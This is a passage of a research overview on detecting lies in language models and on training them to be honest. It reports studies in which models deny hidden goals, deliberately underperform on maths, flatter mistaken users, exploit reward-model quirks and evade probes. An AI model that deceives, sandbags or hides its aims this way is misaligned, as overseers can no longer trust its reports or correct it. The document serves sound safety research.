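# Honesty by Design and Interpretable-by-Construction AI Models as Alternatives to Lie Detection

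## Honesty, belief and what it means to design for them

AI language models answer questions, write software and report on their own work. People act on what these models tell them, but some of it is false. Often the model has no better information, but sometimes it gives the right answer when someone rewords the question, which makes it reasonable to ask whether the false answer was a lie. A lie detector for AI is any method that sorts a finished model's statements into honest ones and lies, using the text, the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, or the numbers inside the model. Researchers are also trying to make lie detectors less necessary in two ways. Honesty training changes a model's behavior so that it lies less, while interpretable design changes how developers build a model so that a person can read what its parts are doing.

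### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates the probability of every word or word fragment that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The calculation runs through a network of layers and depends on a very large set of fixed numbers called weights. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, and researchers examine them for traces of what the model has registered.

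In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a vast body of mostly human writing, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate what people write, including false statements. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text instead of copying examples and receives a score for it (the reward). Training makes high-scoring texts more likely, and the process repeats.

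### One false answer, two models

Take two models and one question: what is the capital of Australia? The answer is Canberra.

The first model, the pressured model, answers "Canberra" when someone asks neutrally for Australia's capital. It also uses this fact in other tasks, so if a tourist wants to visit the federal parliament, it writes an itinerary that ends in Canberra. But when a teacher writes that he is sure the capital is Sydney, has told his class so, and would like confirmation, it answers "Sydney". The second model, the mistaken model, answers "Sydney" to everyone and sends the tourist there too.

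| Case | Belief | Statement | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured model, to the teacher | Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Mistaken model, to the teacher | Sydney | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Mistaken model, giving in to a user who insists on Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes |

A lie is a statement a model makes while believing it false. A model is honest when what it says matches what it believes, and truthful when what it says matches the facts. A model can therefore lie and still say something true, if its belief is mistaken. Evans and colleagues define these terms logically. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, stating S implies that S is true; honest if stating S implies believing S; and undeluded if believing S implies that S is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. A system that says nothing also counts as honest and truthful, so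 designers who aim for either should also require useful answers.

Other authors define "lie" differently. Evans and colleagues reserve the word for a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for truth, because they doubted that the systems of 2021 had beliefs to contradict. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) requires that the statement contradict the speaker's belief and that the speaker intend the listener to accept it.

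Everything here depends on the term "belief", used to mean an internal state that a model treats as true and uses consistently across tasks. Researchers disagree about whether models have such states. MASK avoids part of this dispute by measuring consistency. It asks a model about a fact three times in neutral wording, and adds two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, MASK counts that answer as the model's belief. Otherwise, it treats the model as having no belief on the matter and therefore unable to lie about it. A separate prompt then pressures the model to say something else, and MASK counts a contradiction of the belief as a lie.

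None of the leading models in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difference between the two correlations matters more, because it means that a test of factual knowledge cannot also serve as a test of honesty. One weakness of the procedure is that it assumes a model states its belief when asked a neutral question, so it would count a model that misstated its belief in neutral settings too as mistaken rather than dishonest.

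Real transcripts contain cases like the pressured model's. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), a system prompt tells a model that Castries is not a city in Brazil, that the user does not know this, and that it may lie or be honest. In its written reasoning, the model notes that the honest answer is No, guesses at what the user might want, and ends with Yes. Other cases are less clear, because a statement that contradicts known information can result from confusion. In a transcript from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user asks whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia while claiming that it is Erdenet. The model writes in its reasoning that Ulaanbaatar is definitely right, but answers the true-or-false question with "false". It may have given in to the user, but the wording of its reasoning suggests that it more likely applied "false" to the user's claim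 instead of to the question.

Researchers can also build the mistaken model on purpose. The standard technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they train a model on invented articles and textbook passages that treat a false fact as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about roughly 10,000 such facts, and put each document's fact in a tag before the text. They hoped the model would then treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

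Sutradhar and Roger then tested whether the model used the fact when debugging code or estimating a quantity several steps removed from it, whether it kept to the fact when a user pushed back, and whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they decoded its middle layers. The model did well on the estimates and the decoding test, but it abandoned the fact under challenge more often than models fine-tuned on one fact alone. By "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if it believes, and they accept that behaviour alone cannot prove more.

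### How training comes to reward falsehoods

Training can produce the pressured model without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask human raters which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on the reward model. The best-known side effect of RLHF is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false.

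*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works through the mechanism. In the usual set-up, the reward model gives each answer a score r, such that the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Ideal training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

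In the teacher's example, if raters prefer "Yes, Sydney" to a correction in 60% of comparisons, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model agreed with the teacher 20% of the time before this training, its odds of agreeing were 0.25. With β = 1, the odds rise to 0.375, and the model agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, they rise to about 1.9, and it agrees 65% of the time. Strong optimisation therefore turns a mild preference among raters into the model's usual answer. If the model had initially agreed only once in a thousand times, training with β = 5 would raise that to less than 1%, which is why a model that reliably answers correctly is hard to train into agreeing with the error this way.

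Some raters choose "Sydney" because they share the misconception, and others may choose it because they find agreement kinder. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction, and checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal this.

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the rewards favoured correction on most of them. Picking the top-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made sycophancy worse on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Towards Understanding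 Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that two forms of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning of one large model, while another showed no clear trend. Sycophancy has also reached products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

None of this requires human raters. In an example from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a very small model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital. After reinforcement learning on a signal that involves no raters, it still does so, but falsely adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over three million people. Nothing suggests that these additions are lies. A reward is based on text, and a pressured model and a mistaken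 one could produce the same text.

### Measuring a detector

A common kind of lie detector is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect activations from statements already labelled as honest or lies, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for lies and low for honest statements. The probe then flags any statement that scores above a chosen threshold.

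| | Probe flags it | Probe passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest statement | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that the probe catches, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it wrongly flags, 90 out of 900, or 0.10. Plain accuracy is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on lies and on honest statements, which gives (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85 for the probe and 0.50 for the detector that never flags.

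Both rates change with the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three honest statements score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78.

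A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice if lies are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, then at the two rates in the table the probe catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 other statements, so about one flag in thirteen is right. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that even one false positive or false negative could be too many for high-stakes decisions.

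The table also requires knowing which 100 statements were lies, which is usually unknown for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore test methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, such as hiding a goal. How far these results carry over to ordinary models is a separate question.

### Two routes by design

The first route is to train the model to behave honestly. A developer rewards it for answering "Canberra" to the teacher, or for admitting afterwards that "Sydney" was a lie, and hopes the model will also be honest on questions outside its training data. The network stays as opaque as before. The second route is to constrain the network so that specified internal variables have a known meaning and a known effect on the output, for example by forcing a prediction to pass through a layer of named concepts. Such a model may still lie, but someone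 can inspect how it arrived at the statement.

Evans and colleagues set out much of the first programme, though they preferred standards for truthfulness to standards for honesty. Checking whether an arbitrary system is honest seemed very hard to them, and a developer with something to hide could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. A system with many AI components might also make a false statement even though no component said anything it disbelieved, much as a company can mislead through an uninformed spokesperson. Another problem is what they call strategic delusion, where a system rewarded both for honesty and for stating a falsehood can satisfy both demands by believing the falsehood. Their research ideas included systems trained specifically to be interpretable and "a lie detector for AI", though they noted that a lie detector would pass a deluded system.

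The case for building the structure comes from a different field, research on models that inform parole, bail and medical decisions. The common practice there was to train an opaque model and then fit a second, simpler one to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that if the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Since it doesn't, it is wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may use different inputs.

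Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors to predict re-offending and is used in US courts. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and she has good evidence for this in tables of meaningful facts about people. For images, she cites a network that compares parts of a photograph with learned examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow, and was about as accurate as the opaque network it came from. None of her examples involve language. She grants that interpretable models take more expertise to design and lead to harder computations.

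Researchers have since tried to apply the idea to language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because it shows that a model's activations correlate with a concept but leaves open whether the model uses the concept. The survey also acknowledges that readable models long lacked the power for complex language tasks, and that some newer designs recover performance by letting information bypass the readable parts.

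### Preventing a lie, detecting one, knowing the belief

A developer could prevent the lie by training the pressured model until it answers "Canberra" to the teacher. The teacher benefits without anyone having looked inside the model, but the evidence that prevention worked is limited to good behaviour in the situations someone tested. Detection starts from a statement the model has already made. A perfect detector flags the pressured model's "Sydney" and passes the mistaken model's, but it may not reveal what the pressured model believes instead. Someone who knows the pressured model's beliefs can say that it believes Canberra is the capital even when it has said nothing on the subject, and can detect a lie by comparing what it says with what it believes.

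Prevention can also go wrong if training removes the conflict by changing the model's belief. The pressured model might then become the mistaken one. It would say "Sydney" honestly, and a perfect lie detector would be right not to flag it. Anyone could still catch this error by checking an atlas. But if the claim were one that no outsider can look up, such as a model's account of why it deleted a file, only someone who could read the belief before and after training could detect the change.

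## What lie detectors can establish about a finished model

Developers built most of the AI models now in use without making their workings readable, and nobody can guarantee that training made these models honest. To find out whether such a model lies, researchers have to test the finished model, which they can do in four main ways. They can compare its answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, ask it follow-up questions and score the probabilities of its replies, read its activations with a probe, or have a second model read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

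### Four ways to catch a lie

The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer under pressure with the answers it gives without pressure. A second model translates each answer into a value for the same proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a program checks whether the values match. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated procedure on 86.4% of them. After GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave its pressured answers, they also asked it whether it had told the truth, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases.

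The comparison works well for facts of this kind, because a model has little reason to misstate them to a neutral questioner. It is much weaker for testing whether a model has a hidden aim, because a model with one has reason to lie about it even when the questioner is neutral.

Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) introduced a method based on follow-up questions. After a suspect statement, the tester asks 50 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. For each one, the tester records ln P(yes) − ln P(no), so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.3 gets ln 2, or about 0.69. A classifier trained on labelled examples then scores the 50 numbers together, using patterns that tend to follow a lie. The tester needs the model's output probabilities but nothing from inside the network. They reported an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

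Probes do need access to the network's internal activations. To train the best-known one, the Apollo probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) told a model to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the opening words of a factual statement. The opening is the same in both cases, so the probe learns whatever in the activations reflects the instruction. They set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary chat responses would score above it, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at this setting.

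That figure was too high. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce it only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single word fragments, pooled across all the ordinary responses, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on the original role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

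*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) examined probes that others had trained to separate true statements from false ones. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), these probes misclassified the negations of statements from their own training data. A probe that scores both "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" as true must be responding to something other than truth. Later researchers found a way to handle negation, but a probe still learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it trains on. Researchers may label that difference "lying" when it is something else.

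The AISI study added its own probe, Did-You-Lie. The tester asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations as it answers yes or no. The training examples include models that lie and then either confess or deny it, so the probe cannot simply copy the answer.

In the AISI study, the chain-of-thought judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning and answer but not the instructions to lie. It graded its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a grade of 8 or more counted as a detection.

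### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on models instructed to lie. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly when asked neutrally, and added one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The test covered 31 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights.

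All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is encouraging, because more capable models could have been harder to catch. But the trend is loose. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the comparison.

When a model lies on instruction, a detector may be picking up the instruction rather than the lie. Safety researchers worry more about models whose training gave them something to hide. Model organisms are meant to represent this case, but Cooney and colleagues doubt that many existing ones lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and in either case it would not be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and, for most of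 them, found limited evidence of the beliefs that lying requires, usually because the developers had checked only that the behaviour appeared.

The underlying model can also be a problem. Many of these organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta. Without any special training, that model falsely confessed to four kinds of hidden behaviour on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model's reports about itself are this unreliable, it is hard to say what a detector should find when the model denies something.

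The AISI team therefore trained 13 organisms of its own, using seven designs and two Qwen models. In one design, the model treats the user as female. If the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model uses the feminine form of the verb. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does but should deny it, and then tells the user it doesn't. In another design, the model deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but answers normally in other languages.

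To make an organism, the team wrote a description of the hidden behaviour, recorded how the original model reasoned and answered when following it, had another model tidy the results, and fine-tuned on them without the description. To check for the belief, they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it, and they tested six of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks where the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of theirs. Even a perfectly consistent organism would score below 100%, because the tasks allowed answers that didn't use the belief.

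These are the median results for the three detectors that do not read the chain of thought:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, two of the three detectors did no better than chance, or barely better. The Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold, set on ordinary chat responses, no longer fell between the two groups. An auditor could move the threshold, but would need labelled lies from the model under test to do so, and an auditor who had those would have little need for the detector.

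To find out what caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned the written description of the gender secret and repeated the test. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did just as badly, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

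### Why the chain-of-thought judge held up

The chain-of-thought judge reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the same organisms. This score is partly an artefact of selection, because the team kept only responses in which the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, then gave that reasoning to the judge. A model that hid its gender secret without mentioning it in its reasoning would have been left out of the test. The result therefore shows that a judge can usually recognise a lie when the model has written down what it is hiding, but it is little evidence of how often models do so.

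The judge was much better at detecting instructed lies in models that write separate reasoning. It scored 0.95 or more on most of the capable reasoning models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, older models that do not. No one in the study asked a model to fool the judge by keeping signs of lying out of its reasoning.

### Two hopes, and a circle

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one useful tool among many in an audit. It can be useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than lying in particular, because other evidence can confirm or dismiss what it flags. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model cooperates. One such claim would be that there is less than a 5% chance that the model believes it has a certain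 goal.

The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous hidden goal may be one the model is aware of across many situations, since it would need that awareness to carry out a long plan without getting caught. A single harmful action could be a mistake, but it is a much better reason to expect another if the model is known to hold a harmful goal.

A rough calculation shows how far away this is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it when asked, as it would whether or not it had the goal, and a lie detector classifies the denial as honest. If the detector catches 92% of such lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest denials, the chance that the model has the goal falls from 50% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%. If it catches only 40% of the lies and wrongly flags the same share of honest denials, the chance falls to 0.60/(0.60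 + 0.90), or 40%. The first detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which matches the best result of any single-layer detector for instructed lies on GLM-5.1, one of the strongest models in the AISI study. The second has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which matches the best median on trained lies without the chain of thought.

Even the 8% holds only if the detector does as well on this model's lies as it did on the test lies. To check that, researchers need examples they can confidently label, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not have them. For the strong hope, labelling a statement as a lie requires proof that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has exposed, and it leaves out the lies that no method can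 expose, which matter most.

The AISI team got around this by using the model's reasoning to verify its beliefs. Three of the detectors worked without reading that reasoning, so the test is fairer for them than for the judge. However, Cooney and colleagues note that a lie one method can expose may also be easier for other methods to detect. If so, the true figures for hidden lies would be even lower than those in the table. Wrong labels would instead make the table's figures too low, because even a perfect detector would be marked wrong wherever the model did not really hold the belief.

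The weak hope mostly avoids the circularity. If the detector helps an auditor find an organism's hidden goal, nobody has to prove what the organism believed. The study concludes that current methods cannot achieve the strong hope but that the weak hope remains plausible.

### What detectors learn in place of lying

One possible remedy is better training data. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), an August post on Anthropic's alignment blog, tested whether earlier detectors had failed because they learned from lies that models had not produced themselves. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings. In some, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly when asked neutrally. In others, they denied abilities they had, gave in to mistaken users or invented reasons for their answers.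 The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model before any fine-tuning. Detection carried over between superficially similar lies. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to be less capable. Training on other kinds of lie gave almost no help in detecting deliberate underperformance.

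Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for supposed lies. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star marks a wrong option, and the model picks it and then gives a plausible reason that never mentions the star. The model may be making up an explanation without knowing that the star mattered, in which case asking whether it lied cannot help. Second, some supposed lies may be reflexes, as when an unsure model shifts towards the user's opinion. Third, the situation may change what the model believes. A model playing a drug company's press officer might believe the company's story about a recall while playing the part.

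In all three cases the label "lie" is wrong, so a perfect detector would also fail the test. When the team had GPT-5 check the labels against the full record, about a quarter changed, and many apparent cases of sycophancy turned out to be random variation in the model's answers. Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of model lies, has a similar problem in one of its settings, where an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disputed 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked honest. The score of 0.70 to 0.75 therefore reflects both weak detection and bad labels, and the data do not show how much each contributes.

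Another explanation is that models represent different kinds of truth in different ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these lies, a model answered a science or maths question, then switched its answer when a user who claimed expertise preferred another. The pressured model does the same when it tells the teacher that Sydney is the capital.

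The information was in the activations all the same. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them. Whether one probe would transfer to another dataset depended on the angle between the two probes' directions, provided that the calculation gives more weight to directions in which the activations actually vary:

cos(A, B) = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ · w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This quantity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. It explains failures but cannot predict them, because finding w_b takes labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

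Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make probes worse at detecting lies. On the larger Llama model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the developer turned the model into the chat assistant that people talk to, and 0.62 afterwards.

Role-play exposes another weakness of lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a character's false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant would say. Whether it is a lie in the ordinary sense depends on what the model believes while playing the character, but the user receives a false answer in either case.

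Most existing probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but they could have achieved this by recognising instructions. The false answers always came with instructions to play a character, and the true ones never did. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instructions, the Apollo probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama 3.3 70B, and Did-You-Lie's fell from 0.901 to 0.328. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to give true answers higher lie scores than false ones.

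A simple test suggests why. The researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the correct "(13)", in the wrong brackets, with the incorrect "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such pairs. These probes seem to respond largely to whether the model follows its instructions, which in their training data nearly always coincided with honesty.

The same team trained a new probe on examples in which obeying the instructions means giving a false answer, to separate obedience from truth. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test with the same instructions for both answers, while the best earlier probe scored 0.901. It also got perfect scores on three tests of misleading cues, though this is less impressive because its training data were designed around those cues. On a newer Gemma model, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171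 on role-play, so there must be other misleading cues that nobody has yet identified.

### Where detectors help

Detectors do better when the auditor knows what kind of lie to look for. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes like Apollo's with many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The probe trained with the standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement pair raised the mean to only 0.721. When they chose the best probe for each dataset from those trained with instructions describing particular forms of deception, the mean rose to 0.797. On MASK's questions about known facts, instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

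The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the probe for each dataset after seeing how it performed there. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that an auditor who knows the form of deception beforehand could often beat the standard probe too. For example, a bank worried that its assistant conceals fees could train a probe to detect concealment, without needing it to recognise other kinds of lie.

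Asking a capable model whether a transcript contains a lie can also work. In tests by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. However, some of the transcripts contained an explicit order to lie, which any careful reader would notice. The labels also came from another large model that had read the same conversations, so the two may have agreed partly because they interpret text in similar ways. Such a model could still be useful for monitoring when a lie contradicts something else in the transcript. It would have much less evidence if the monitored model flatly denied a hidden goal and wrote nothing else about it.

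An auditor may also want to know what a model is withholding, even if it has not yet said anything false. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model will not reveal, and recommends using it alongside other checks in an audit. One reason for this caution is that a model organism in the same work learned through training to evade the readout.

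## Training models to answer and report honestly

A lie detector doesn't change the model it tests. A developer who finds that a model lies under pressure will usually want to fix it, and the easiest way is to train it further on examples of a model telling the truth under similar pressure.

### What an example contains and what the loss rewards

This technique is called honesty fine-tuning. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, built their examples at Anthropic around instructions that push a model to deceive. In one, the model plays a car mechanic who is told to play down dangerous faults. A user asks whether it has any deceptive goals that could cause harm. The example ends with the answer the researchers want, which is yes, because the model's instructions tell it to play down serious safety problems. In another type of example, the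 mechanic has already told a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal. The driver asks whether the advice was honest, and the model admits that it wasn't.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, generate about 10,000 harmful sets of instructions. They then asked it questions about those instructions and told it to answer honestly. The training examples leave out the order to be honest, so a model trained on them learns to answer honestly without being told to.

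Training adjusts the weights to make the wanted answer more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of the word fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of its answer about deceptive goals. That word adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds about 0.1. Each later word in the answer adds to the loss in the same way.

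The loss formula has no term for what the model believes. A model that checks its instructions and reports them gets a low loss, but so does a model that has learned to answer "yes" whenever a question sounds like an accusation. A dataset containing only confessions cannot distinguish the two, so some researchers add cases where the honest answer is that nothing was wrong.

Developers can write honest answers only about secrets they know, and for those, honesty training is hardly necessary. It becomes valuable if the model also becomes honest about a goal it picked up in training that no instruction mentions, or about subjects on which nobody could have written the right answer.

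### Anthropic's five dishonest models

Wang and colleagues tested this in five settings where a model lies. They used no labels or examples from those settings, because a developer would have none in the cases that matter most.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Sonnet 3.7 misstates facts to suit an assigned role | It answers correctly without the pressure |
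| Harm pressure | Sonnet 3.7 picks the wrong option when the user seems to intend harm | It picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password | It does well with the password |
| Secret constraint | A fine-tuned Sonnet 3.7 follows an encrypted instruction and denies knowing of one | It obeys the instruction |
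| Hidden objective | A fine-tuned Haiku 3.5 exploits quirks of reward models and denies having such an aim | It hints at the aim when made to speak as someone other than the assistant |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the models' average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that told the fine-tuned model it was in an "honest-only" mode raised the rate to 65%, so training accounts for 25 of the 38 points gained.

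The researchers looked for questions that bring out lies, so the starting figure does not mean that Claude lied in 73% of its ordinary conversations. In the harm-pressure setting, they kept only questions on which Sonnet lied, which makes its starting honesty rate 0% by construction. They also tried many variants on these five settings and reported the best one, so the same method would probably score below 65% on a sixth setting.

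Three of the five models had learned to lie through fine-tuning, and almost any further training might make them forget how to lie. To test this, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text. The honesty data clearly worked better than any of these, so forgetting cannot fully explain the improvement.

Scores also varied widely around the average. The best combination scored close to 80% or higher on MASK, harm pressure and the secret constraint. On the hidden objective, fine-tuning reached only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Some confessions on that test were specific, such as the model saying that it recommended chocolate in recipes whether or not it belonged there, which was one of the quirks in its training. But Wang and colleagues are unsure how much the model knows about its own goal, and therefore what the highest possible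 score would be.

The password-locked model does maths badly in nearly every conversation, so it may simply be confused when the password is missing. When the researchers had it write the user's next message, 77% of the messages following wrong solutions said the solution was wrong, but so did 40% of those following correct solutions. Even so, honesty training improved the model's maths without the password, which is hard to explain if the model was unaware that it was underperforming.

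A developer can question an honesty-trained copy of a model about the original without releasing the copy, so it can be useful even if it refuses harmless fiction or has other side effects. The best such copy classified the original's statements as true or false with an average AUROC of 0.88. Without honesty training, the model already reached 0.82 when asked to judge its own statements, so the training changed what the models said more than how well they recognised falsehoods.

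Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate honest persona that would not be affected by the training that made the model lie. This did no better than plain fine-tuning. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it to be honest made the ordinary assistant more honest too.

### Models that learned to censor

Most of these settings are artificial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more natural case, open-weight models that Chinese developers train to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked how Chinese policy has affected Uyghur traditions, Alibaba's Qwen3 usually answers that the government has always protected them, but it occasionally describes the restrictions accurately.

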